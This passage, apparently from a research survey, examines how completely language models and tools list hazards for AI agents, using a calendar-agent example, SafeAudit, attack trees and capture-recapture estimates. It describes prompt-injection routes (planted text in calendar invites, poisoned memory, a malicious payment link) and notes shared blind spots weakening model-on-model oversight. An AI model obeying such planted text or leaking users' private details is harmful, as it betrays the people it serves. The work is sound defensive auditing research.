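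Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard, and this choice can greatly change the result. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compares different models' analyses. It first matched entries by their identifiers, which produced total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. It then matched entries by shared words. For losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints, this method's match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those of a language model that compared meanings.

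For example, "discloses health details" and "reveals a medical appointment" share no words, so a method based on shared words would count the clinic hazard as missing. A method based on meaning would probably match them, but it might also match "emails the wrong time to Bob" with "emails the time to the wrong Bob", which would hide an omission. The researchers treat the meaning-based figure as an upper bound. Mollaeefar and colleagues also matched threats by meaning, so wording alone is less likely to explain the tools' low scores.

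Finally, strict scoring penalises a model for real hazards that the experts overlooked. Qi and colleagues instead had two independent teams of experts validate the results, so they could credit ChatGPT with unsafe control actions missing from the published analyses. This is fairer to the model, but it can make the comparison one-sided, because ChatGPT got several rounds of questions while the original analysts had no chance to add what they might have found with more time.

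## Whether models miss particular kinds of hazard

If a model leaves a hazard off its list by chance, asking again will probably turn it up. But if something about the model or the question causes the omission, asking again will mostly reproduce it, and the auditor will need a different question, a different model or a person. Auditors need to distinguish these two cases, which they can't do from an average coverage figure.

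Suppose a single run lists a given hazard with probability *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model mentions the calendar agent's wrong meeting times in half of its runs, four runs would all miss them only 6 per cent of the time. If it mentions that the agent could reveal appointment titles in one run out of a hundred, four runs would all miss this hazard 96 per cent of the time, and a hundred runs would all miss it 37 per cent of the time. Random and systematic misses therefore differ in degree. The difference also depends on the prompt, since the same model might name the appointment titles at once if asked what private information the agent could reveal.

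Chen and Fleming's repeated queries about patents showed a mixture of the two. The first repeats recovered many missing components, but later ones recovered almost no more.

Numerical estimates make it easier to separate errors a model repeats from errors that vary between answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate roughly. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied between answers. For the median model, the common part made up about 91 per cent of the variance. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. Without the common part, it would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 per cent. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied,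 changed the result by about 1 per cent at most.

Running a model repeatedly should help more with hazard lists than with estimates, because a merged list includes any hazard that appears in at least one run, whereas averaging doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. The models were also fairly small, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones.

### How SafeAudit searches for gaps

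The best evidence about tool-using agents comes from SafeAudit, which Chen and colleagues described in March 2026. It looks for unsafe behaviour that existing agent safety benchmarks don't test. Researchers often build those benchmarks by having a model generate cases and experts review them, so the gaps in a benchmark are partly what a model-written list still misses after expert review.

SafeAudit begins by giving a model the tools in an agent's environment and having it write 25 workflow patterns. Each pattern has a user's goal, a chain of tool calls and a failure point, where one step returns something ambiguous, deceptive or out of date and a later step treats it as reliable. For the calendar agent, the chain might be `list_events`, `update_event`, `send_email`, and the ambiguity might be that the calendar contains two meetings with Bob. The prompt specifies a mix of three-call chains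 and chains of four or five calls, because Chen and colleagues found that this made the cases more varied.

The model then turns each pattern into 20 test cases by changing the user and the situation. One user might be a start-up's finance chief running payroll, and another a charity's treasurer paying out grants. Users also differ in how much they leave to the agent. Some are in a hurry, and some have told it not to check back with them. This gives 500 cases per environment.

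To decide whether a benchmark already covers a case, Chen and colleagues use a test they call rule resistance. They count a case as new only if the safety rules drawn from the benchmark fail to prevent it. They don't compare descriptions, which is unreliable because different words can describe the same hazard.

To get the rules, a model reads each case in the benchmark and writes an instruction, starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would have prevented the failure. A program picks a small set of rules that together make the benchmark's cases safe, and a person removes duplicates. This leaves between seven and 20 rules per environment. The researchers then add the rules to the agent's instructions in turn and rerun the generated cases, dropping each case once a judge model labels the agent's behaviour safe. The result is

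uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after every rule / all cases generated

Suppose a benchmark for the calendar agent yields the rule "MUST NOT send confidential files outside the company". The rule would stop the agent from emailing a salary spreadsheet to a supplier, so a generated case about that is covered, even if the benchmark's own case was about a contract. A case in which the agent emails the wrong Bob at the same company is uncovered, because the rule doesn't stop it.

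### What direct prompting left out

Chen and colleagues compared SafeAudit with two other ways of generating cases. In direct prompting, a model is given the agent's tools and lists ways the agent could fail. SIRAJ, an existing method they adapted, starts from fixed categories of risk, such as leaked data, lost property and physical harm.

They used four environments from each of three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers harmful requests such as fraud and harassment, and ToolSafety covers misuse of online services. With GPT-4o-mini running the agent, 31.8 per cent of the email cases from direct prompting stayed unsafe under all the rules, compared with 56.4 per cent of SafeAudit's. In the health environment, the rates were 20.2 and 69.6 per cent. Averaging the four environments in each benchmark gives the following uncovered rates:

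| Benchmark | Direct prompting | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 26% | 33% | 60% |
| AgentHarm | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| ToolSafety | 35% | 45% | 60% |

The researchers repeated the test with two other models running the agent, for 36 comparisons in all. SIRAJ beat SafeAudit in five, and direct prompting never had the highest rate. SIRAJ's largest lead was 50.0 to 34.6 per cent, for an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B with web utilities such as link and QR-code tools. Three of the five were on AgentHarm, where the danger lies mainly in what the user asks for, so a list of harms is a natural place to start. SafeAudit's lead was widest on everyday tasks, where the user makes a reasonable request and the agent goes wrong while carrying it out.

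The hazards that SafeAudit targets arise between steps, and they are easy to picture for the calendar agent.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing silently between several matches | Two colleagues are called Bob, and the agent emails the first one it finds |
| Acting on stale details | Bob moves the meeting after the agent has read the calendar, and the agent overwrites his change |
| Skipping a check | `update_event` fails, and the agent announces the new time anyway |
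| Mixing up threads | The agent answers one of Bob's invitations but copies the video link from another |

Chen and colleagues give a more serious example of mixed-up threads. An agent replied to the right email about an invoice. The user had asked it to use the payment link from that email, but it took the link from a different, forwarded message that may have been malicious. An auditor who looked only at the reply would have seen nothing wrong.

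An STPA table doesn't guarantee that a model will list these hazards either, because one entry is enough to fill a cell. SafeAudit explores each cell more thoroughly, but its prompt could lead a model away from other hazards. The prompt gives ambiguous, deceptive and stale information as examples of bad information. The title of the clinic appointment is none of these, and is a problem only because it is private.

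A further analysis suggests that many of the uncovered cases were of kinds missing from the benchmark. A model labelled each case by how the fault arose, where in the agent's work it occurred and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's uncovered cases had a combination of labels that was missing from the benchmark. But a new value for any one label was enough to make a combination count as new, so the result depends on how finely the model divided the cases.

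SafeAudit and direct prompting each produced 500 cases, so the number of cases doesn't explain why direct prompting did worse. This suggests that direct prompting systematically misses some hazards. A stricter test would repeat the direct prompt many times and record whether particular hazards, such as the mixed-up threads, ever appeared.

### How much the uncovered rate can prove

The uncovered rate is a share of the cases a model generated, so it doesn't measure how many hazards exist. If a model wrote 500 versions of the problem with the two Bobs and the agent failed every one, the uncovered rate would be 100 per cent even though the list contained only one hazard. Chen and colleagues also found that SafeAudit's rate rose as they evaluated more of its cases and then levelled off. Because the rate is a share, that plateau doesn't mean that there were no new hazards left to find.

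The rate also depends on which model runs the agent. In five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, SafeAudit's uncovered rate was 6.6 to 13.4 per cent with GPT-5. For email it was 9.8 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. The email agent faced the same hazards with both models, but GPT-5 avoided more of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its safety training and its ability to apply the benchmark's rules to unfamiliar cases. Some of GPT-4o-mini's uncovered cases may therefore reflect a weak model failing to apply a relevant rule rather than a gap in the benchmark. GPT-5 is no longer current, so newer agents may fail even fewer of these cases.

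One language model wrote the cases and another judged them. The main judge was a small model trained for the purpose, with an accuracy of 91.5 per cent. When GPT-4.1 judged the email cases instead, direct prompting scored 33.6 per cent and SafeAudit 45.8 per cent, half the difference found with the main judge. SafeAudit stayed ahead in all four environments where the researchers tried both judges, so the finding that it does better is more secure than the size of its lead.

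The prompts also favoured SafeAudit. Its prompt told the model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, while the direct prompt asked only for diverse, specific and realistic failures. The instruction to discard easily blocked patterns targets what the uncovered rate measures, so some of SafeAudit's lead may come from it rather than from the workflows. A team could add the same instruction to a direct prompt. The instruction also makes SafeAudit's output a poor threat scope on its own, because a complete list needs the obvious hazards too.

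A model found plenty of the hazards that arise between steps when the prompt made it work through the tool calls, and fewer with plain prompting. This supports both people who distrust model-written lists and defenders of structured methods. But the researchers had already written the general form of the failure into the structured prompt, so the model supplied instances of the ambiguity and stale information it had been told to look for.

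### Narrow questions and short answers

Chen and Fleming argue that one reason language models systematically omit hazards is that they favour likely continuations over exhaustive answers. A model asked for hazards is likely to list a handful of plausible ones, and without a framework it has no test for whether the list is complete. In their trial on 100 patents, models asked for every safety concern listed about four per patent. When ordinary code combined each component with each type of unsafe action and had the model fill in the details, the average was 111 per patent.

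That larger number overstates the real hazards, because it counts combinations of components, which multiply quickly as the list of components grows, and some will not be real hazards. The listed components were also often wrong. After four queries, only 17 per cent of the entries were correct. A series of checks by the model raised this to 74 per cent, but the checks also removed some real components that the repeated queries had found, reducing the share of real components that the list included from 92 to 81 per cent.

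The wording of a request can also lead a model to omit a danger that its input clearly describes. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested four models on 64 radiology descriptions, each containing a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped around a lung. The models reported the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings. When they were asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the rate fell to 53 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 48 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 8 per cent for GPT-4o.

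The models could evidently recognise the danger, and they usually did the requested work properly. To the objection that they were just following instructions, Shin argues that instructions also cause the human version of the effect, in which people told to count basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. For an audit, it hardly matters whether the models failed to notice the hazard or were just following instructions, because the hazard goes unlisted either way.

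Newer models differed from one another. GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding in every usable answer to the narrow request, though only nine pairs of answers were usable. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in most cases, even when told to mention nothing beyond what was asked. The tendency to omit the finding therefore varies by model, and greater capability alone doesn't remove it.

Shin also tested a remedy. GPT-4o-mini wrote the narrow reports for 24 scenarios and left out the dangerous finding in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each description with an open-ended request to flag anything critical that the report had omitted, and it restored all 24 findings. It raised three false alarms on 24 similar scenarios with no hidden danger.

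These experiments are about radiology, and models judged the answers. If the effect carries over to agents, a request for "security threats to this calendar agent" could lead a model to leave out the accident with the clinic appointment. Structured methods might have the same problem. A model asked only how `update_event` could come too late may detect that `list_events` exposes private titles but not report it. A sensible precaution is to follow the structured analysis with a separate, open-ended request for anything it left out.

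That precaution has a limit, because the description in each of Shin's scenarios included the dangerous finding and the critic only had to notice it. Someone auditing an agent often has to infer a hazard that no document mentions.

### Whether a second model fills the gaps

An audit team that uses models from different companies may find that they share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

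Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is the level expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Similarity still rose with capability when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. The researchers warn that models used to oversee other models may share blind spots with them.

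More recent work has found shared errors in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

None of these figures reveals how often one model would list a hazard that another had missed. For that, the closest evidence is from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which recorded which questions about images each of 17 models got right. The correlation between two models' records averaged 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. If two models each miss a share *m* of the hazards and their omissions have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

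*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 35 per cent, the share of hazards Siddique assumes a model misses, two models would both miss 12 per cent of the hazards if their omissions were independent, and 24 per cent if the correlation were 0.53. Adding a second model would still help, but about half as much as it would if the omissions were independent. Omissions from hazard lists may be more or less correlated than mistakes about images.

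A team should merge the models' lists and check each entry, since a vote would discard any hazard that only one model listed. In the earlier comparison of emergency-brake analyses, for example, only Llama's list included the loss of data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The legal questions gave no way to tell which model was right, but a reviewer can check each hazard against the agent's tools.

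Using a second model as a checker is riskier. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated the less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A model checking a hazard list could similarly overlook a missing hazard that it would have left out itself. Shin's critic avoided this problem because the omissions came from the narrow request, and the critic received a broader one. But a broader request would do little to reveal a hazard that neither model tends to consider.

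### Gaps that models can inherit

Some omissions come from the methods and literature that a model draws on. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) tested three threat-modelling methods designed for AI software on a company's system that uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. It then compared the results with a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation.

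Nine of the ten risks were relevant to the system. All three methods found three of them: threats to sensitive information, poisoned data and attempts to overload the system. Two methods also found a fourth, planted instructions. None found the other five, which were supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of its instructions, misinformation, and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than its task requires.

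The calendar agent could have both of the first two problems. Its `send_email` tool can email anyone, although the agent only needs to email people invited to a meeting. If another company supplies the connection to the calendar, an update could change what `list_events` returns without the agent's developer noticing.

The researchers applied these methods to a single system, using a partly automated tool for one of them, so the gaps come from the methods and not from a language model asked to list threats. But a model that uses one of these methods would start from the same categories. One of the three methods draws on public catalogues of AI attacks and still missed the same five risks. The methods were still useful. One of the company's developers said of data leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

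Research on attacking agents also covers some hazards more than others. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that had attacked agents and published their materials. Most of the attacks used planted instructions, attempts to bypass safety training, poisoned memory or manipulated tools. Sixteen of the studies tested an agent working alone. Fewer studies covered human oversight, weaknesses in governance or harm that persists from one session to the next. For example, a false note that entered the calendar agent's memory in March might send Bob's emails to the wrong address in June.

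Baek and colleagues stress that their sample doesn't represent all research. But if a model's training data on agents came mainly from such work, it would cover planted instructions much more than users who approve emails without reading them. It would also be mostly about attackers, so the model might give little weight to accidents.

An audit of different software had some of the same weaknesses. In *SPECA*, Kamba and Sannai (2026) had a model turn the specification for an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain into a checklist, then used the checklist to examine 11 programs. The original version of SPECA missed all seven of the more serious problems that they analysed afterwards. Four involved details of the specification or unstated assumptions, two involved timing, and one involved an outside software library. Stale calendar data is also a timing problem, and an outside library is part of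 the supply chain, but seven cases from blockchain software can't establish what models miss about agents.

If an auditor asks specifically about timing, outside components and excessive permissions, a model has a good chance of finding hazards it would otherwise miss. Unstated assumptions, such as the assistant's undocumented access to the calendar, are harder to ask about.

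## How an incomplete list can be detected

An auditor can find what a hazard list lacks only by comparing it with another source, such as a model of the system, a second list, a set of known flaws or a record of past failures. Each comparison can reveal only the hazards that the other source includes or implies, and some hazards are missing from every source an auditor is likely to have.

### Attack trees

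*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to search for the routes an attacker might take. The attacker's goal goes at the top of a diagram and branches into smaller goals. The attacker needs to achieve only one branch at an OR node, but all of them at an AND node. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or having it badly installed. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the thief has to both listen to the owner and get the owner to say the numbers.

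A tree for the calendar agent could start with the goal of learning about the clinic appointment:

- **Learn about the appointment from the agent (OR)**
  - Make the agent send the details by planting instructions (AND)
    - Get text into the calendar (OR)
      - Send the user an invitation
      - Edit the description of a shared event
    - Have the model obey the text
    - Have `send_email` accept an outside address
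  - Make the agent give the appointment as an excuse (AND)
    - Book a meeting with the user at noon
    - Have the agent move the meeting and explain why

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave such diagrams an exact meaning. A tree stands for a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of steps from the ends of the branches. An OR node pools the attacks of its branches, while an AND node joins one attack from each branch in every possible combination. The tree above therefore contains

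(2 × 1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3

attacks: two with planted instructions and one with a meeting at noon. Mauw and Oostdijk treat two trees as equivalent if they produce the same set, however differently they are drawn. The layout adds no attacks of its own, but it gives the analyst a reason to ask at every OR node whether there is another way.

That question can also reveal accidental hazards. A nosy colleague might book the noon meeting as a trick, but the same email goes out if Bob booked it weeks ago for ordinary reasons. An analyst looking only for attacks would still have found the clinic disclosure.

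Schneier also used trees to estimate costs. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Omitting a branch at an OR node can therefore make the estimate too high, while omitting one at an AND node can make it too low. If the analyst leaves out the branch with the noon meeting, the attack seems to require a model that obeys planted text, when a calendar invitation with no hidden text would be enough.

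The diagram doesn't show where a branch is missing. Schneier accepted that an analyst may forget an attack, and advised giving the tree to someone else to extend, if necessary several times over a few months. Each goal also needs its own tree. The tree above covers only ways of learning about the appointment, so extending it will never uncover the hazard that Bob isn't notified of the new time.

### Checking a tree against a model of the system

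A program can do part of this search if it has a formal model of the system. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) describes the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. It replaces the short label on each node with two conditions, one that holds before the attack and one after. For the calendar agent, the first might be that only the user has the appointment details, and the second that someone else has them too.

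Let *P* be all the paths through the system that achieve a node's goal, and *C* the paths that its branches describe. Audinot and colleagues define four properties:

| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | *C* ∩ *P* ≠ ∅ | At least one path in the branches achieves the goal |
| Under-Match | *C* ⊆ *P* | Every path in the branches achieves the goal |
| Over-Match | *C* ⊇ *P* | The branches include every path that achieves the goal |
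| Match | *C* = *P* | The branches include those paths and no others |

Under-Match is enough for someone looking for a single weakness, but a defender needs Over-Match, because any path in *P* but not in *C* is a missing attack.

Audinot and colleagues give the example of a building in which an attacker wants to reach a safe undetected. The tree has one branch through a window and one through two locked doors, which together cover every path to the safe. They then add a roof window to the system model and specify in both branches that it is closed. The path through an open roof window now reaches the safe but fits neither branch, so the tree fails the Over-Match test.

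The same test could expose the calendar accident. If the tree has only the branch with planted instructions, a program searching the system model would still find the path `list_events`, `update_event`, `send_email`, in which private details reach Bob without any planted text. The search does not depend on motive, so it would report the path even though nobody attacked the agent.

Audinot and colleagues show that a program can run all four tests in polynomial time for OR nodes and for steps in a fixed order, so the tests are usually practical in those cases. AND nodes are harder because their steps can overlap in many ways, and some of the tests become intractable in the worst case. Audinot and colleagues also expect few trees drawn by people to have the full Match property, since experts seldom know the system perfectly.

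*Attack trees* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that looks for paths that start and end in the same states as a listed attack but are missing from the tree. In one example, the tree covers disabling one of two alarms, and the method also finds that an intruder could cut the power. Such a path is a warning that the tree may be incomplete, and an expert decides whether it is a real attack.

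This warning depends on the attacks already in the tree. If they all end with a stranger reading about the clinic, a path that ends with Bob reading about it finishes in a different state and triggers no warning. Both methods also depend on the system model, and Pinchinat and colleagues point out that the model used in their check may differ from the real system. If Audinot and colleagues had left the roof window out of their model, the tree would have passed. Similarly, a secretary who is missing from the calendar agent's model will be missing from every path. The methods are therefore strong tests of internal completeness but do not test external completeness.

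### Trees that models draw and grade

Drawing a tree for every threat takes an expert a long time, but language models can now do it in minutes. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) describe in *THREATFOREST* a system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code, lists threats and draws attack trees for them. They tested it on seven applications using Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, it produced 14 trees per application, with 241 steps in total, took about nine minutes and cost less than eight dollars.

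Fixed code checks each stage. It confirms, for example, that every threat refers to a component found in the source code and that the links between steps are valid. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that these checks catch only structural faults. A well-formed but incorrect entry passes, and so does a set of well-formed trees that omits an important threat.

Anyone could find two apparent gaps in ThreatForest's output by counting. It listed exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications, which ranged from a chatbot to a system for factory equipment. Such different systems are unlikely to have the same number of threats, so the tool probably tends to list 12 regardless of the application. The design also calls for a tree for each threat, but the tool produced only nine trees for the chatbot's 12 threats.

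Leo and colleagues judged quality with three model raters, each given different instructions, and a fourth model that could lower a score but not raise it. The threats scored 0.63 out of 1 and the trees 0.64. The criteria included completeness, but the raters used the same description of the application as the generator. If the first stage missed a component, the raters had no way to detect that its threats were absent.

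Leo and colleagues acknowledge that a model rater can share blind spots with the model that wrote the analysis. They had a judge from a different model family rescore a sample, and it came within one level of the panel, on a five-level scale, for 97.6 per cent of the graded criteria. This shows that the scores weren't peculiar to one family, but two models will also agree if they both miss the same threat. Leo and colleagues accept that such blind spots could remain, and they leave the final check to human experts.

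The panel's scores are also a poor measure of breadth. When the researchers asked the same model for the whole analysis in a single call, it wrote 87 steps per application instead of about 240, yet scored slightly higher overall (0.68 compared with 0.63). The extra steps may have been weaker, or the raters may have found it easier to judge the steps they were shown than to notice missing ones.

### Test systems with known flaws

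In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (May 2026) replaced the expert reference list with the known flaws of two deliberately vulnerable applications. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, an imitation bank with an AI customer-support assistant, has 63. These lists serve as an oracle, an independent source of truth for scoring threat models.

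The researchers tested ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which uses GPT-5 and looks up threats in published catalogues. They compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the lists of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

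| Application | Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, basic input | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documentation | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the two documented versions merged | 58 of 63 |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

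The first batch of documentation raised coverage, but the second didn't raise it further. Merging the two results did, so each included flaws that the other had missed.

The most useful finding for an auditor is that an overall score can hide a missing category of flaw. Microsoft's tool scored 56 per cent overall on VulnBank, covering every session-management and client-side flaw but none of the ten in the AI assistant. ThreMoLIA's best versions covered all ten.

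ThreMoLIA's high scores call for caution because both applications are public and GPT-5 may have seen them and their flaws in training. The researchers renamed the applications before the test, but a model could still recognise one from its unusual mixture of features. Any such advantage would disappear on a company's private agent.

The score also doesn't penalise false entries, so a tool that listed every threat in every catalogue would cover almost everything. Adamov and colleagues reply that a reasonable threat need not match a flaw in the particular application, and that the number of valid threats a tool can list has no natural limit. They also had a model remove invented entries before scoring. These are fair reasons to leave false entries out of a coverage figure. But a vague entry, such as "the agent mishandles private data" for the calendar agent, might still earn credit for several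 flaws at once.

An audit team could plant flaws in a copy of its own agent, ask a model to list the copy's hazards, and check whether the flaws appear. For example, a developer might let `send_email` accept any address, remove the privacy marks from events and add an "always allow" button. If the model lists the first two flaws but not the third, the team has some evidence that the model overlooks problems with human approval.

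Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace this practice to a method for estimating how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose a search finds eight of ten planted bugs and 12 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are also about 80 per cent of the total, so there are about 15 real bugs in all. But they cite a warning that planted bugs tend to be much easier to find, which makes the estimate too low. Using this method on a hazard list has a further problem, because people can only plant the kinds of flaws they think of.

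### Estimating what is missing from the overlap between lists

Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If most of the second group already have marks, the population is probably small. Software inspectors borrowed the method, which is called capture-recapture, by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch. If the first list has *n*₁ entries, the second has *n*₂ and *m* entries are on both, the estimated total is

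*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The method is attractive for hazard lists because it seems not to need a complete list to check against. An auditor can use two lists and their overlap to make a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both.

ThreMoLIA's results on VulnBank make it possible to check such an estimate against a known answer. The calculation is not in Adamov and colleagues' paper, but it needs only their published totals. The two documented versions covered 54 and 52 vulnerabilities, and 58 when merged. If merging simply combined the two sets, the overlap was

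54 + 52 − 58 = 48

and the estimated total is

54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5

The method therefore suggests that the merged list of 58 vulnerabilities is complete to within half a vulnerability, but VulnBank has 63, so the list is missing five.

The estimate fails because the two versions tended to miss the same flaws. Of the 63 flaws, one version missed nine and the other missed 11. If these omissions had been independent, about 1.6 flaws would have been missed by both (9 × 11 / 63), but five were. The correlation between their omissions was 0.41, even though the two versions had received different documentation.

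People who inspect software have the same problem to a lesser degree. The formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find, but in practice everybody finds the obvious ones, so the lists overlap more than they would if that were true. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected for known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and they proposed a correction based on past experience.

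Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors and a version of capture-recapture that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations favoured the same version, but that the field still needed experience of using it in practice. An audit team can easily get four lists by running a model four times, but those runs are much more alike than four inspectors, who differ in experience and training.

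A much larger test shows that agreement between repeated runs can be misleading. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had coding agents search for bugs in 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. At its medium setting, GPT-5.6 Luna found 7.6 per cent of these bugs. On average, 57 per cent of the findings from one of its runs also appeared in another run.

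If that second figure is taken as the overlap between two runs, capture-recapture would give a badly wrong estimate. The method uses the share of one run's findings that another run repeats to estimate the share of all bugs that a single run finds. It would therefore estimate that Luna finds 57 per cent of the bugs, more than seven times the share of the maintainers' bugs that it found. (This comparison, too, is not in the paper.) Paina and colleagues describe the search as having a stable core of findings that recur in most runs and an endless supply of rare ones.

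Different models tended to find and miss the same bugs. Other models found one of the maintainers' bugs 87 per cent of the time when all nine Luna runs had found it, but only 5 per cent of the time when none of them had. A second model may therefore confirm the first model's list and still miss most of what that list left out.

The overlap between lists is better used as an alarm. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a version of capture-recapture that counts how many items turned up only once (*f*₁) and how many turned up twice (*f*₂). If *S* is the number of different items found so far, then the total is estimated to be at least

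*S* + *f*₁ × (*f*₁ − 1) / (2 × (*f*₂ + 1))

Suppose ten runs on the calendar agent produce 20 different hazards, of which six appear once and two appear twice. The estimate is 20 + 6 × 5 / (2 × 3) = 25, so the model could probably find at least five more hazards, and the team should do more runs. But if all 20 hazards appear in several runs, the estimate is 20, even if the model never mentions revealing appointment titles. According to the paper, the method can estimate how many hazards a particular way of sampling has yet to find, but not how many no sampling would find.

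The team also has to remove false entries first. An invented hazard is likely to appear in only one run, so a few of them can make a nearly complete search look far from complete.

Asking about smaller parts of a system may reveal more than repeating the same question. When Paina and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to audit each of 20 projects as a whole, it reported 86 findings in total and recovered 0.6 per cent of the maintainers' bugs. When they divided the same code into small groups of files and provided background information for each, it reported 3,472 findings and recovered 7.9 per cent. An auditor could likewise ask about each of the calendar agent's tools in turn. If the new lists contain many valid hazards missing from the first list, the first list was incomplete.

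### Models that look for missing requirements

Some hazards are missing from a list because the document it was drawn from never mentions the subject. Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023), in *Using Language Models for Enhancing the Completeness of Natural-language Requirements*, looked for such gaps with BERT, an early language model that fills in blanked-out words. They hid part of each of 40 requirements documents, blanked out words in the rest and had BERT predict the missing words. They checked whether the predictions included terms that occurred only in the hidden part.

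*Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023) reports that BERT's suggestions were highly effective at identifying missing terms, that BERT did better than simpler methods, and that a filter removed much of the noise. Suppose the calendar agent's specification says that the agent emails attendees when it moves a meeting. If BERT suggests "interpreters" or "organisers" in place of "attendees", and neither word occurs in the document, a reviewer has a reason to ask whether those people need to be told. That could reveal the interpreter who is booked for Bob's meeting but isn't on the invitation.

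The method would help little with the clinic disclosure, because a specification for a calendar agent already contains words such as "event", "title" and "email". The hazard comes from a combination of them that nobody considered. Current models can suggest whole requirements instead of single words, so they may find some of these combinations.

A team could also test a model by removing a third of the entries from a hazard list that experts had reviewed, giving the model the rest and counting how many of the removed entries it restores. The team knows the correct answers in advance, and if the list is private, the model can't have memorised them. But somebody had already thought of every removed hazard, so a high score is weak evidence that the model can find hazards nobody has listed.

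### Checklists and incident records

The quickest check is to compare the list with a published catalogue, such as OWASP's guidance on agents or MITRE ATLAS, a collection of known attacks on AI systems. This works well for finding missing categories. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used an OWASP list to find the five risks that all three of their threat-modelling methods had missed.

Comparing a list with a catalogue is a much weaker check if the model used that catalogue to write the list. ThreMoLIA retrieves threats from several OWASP lists and from ATLAS, so comparing its output with them would mostly test whether the retrieval worked. The auditor needs a catalogue that did not influence the list, which is hard to guarantee because the best-known ones are probably in every model's training data.

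A list with an entry under every heading can also give false reassurance. ThreatForest labels each step of its attack trees with a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods in 14 broad categories. In five of the seven applications, the labels covered all 14. But the model raters judged only 29 per cent of the labels defensible, so some categories may have had no defensible label.

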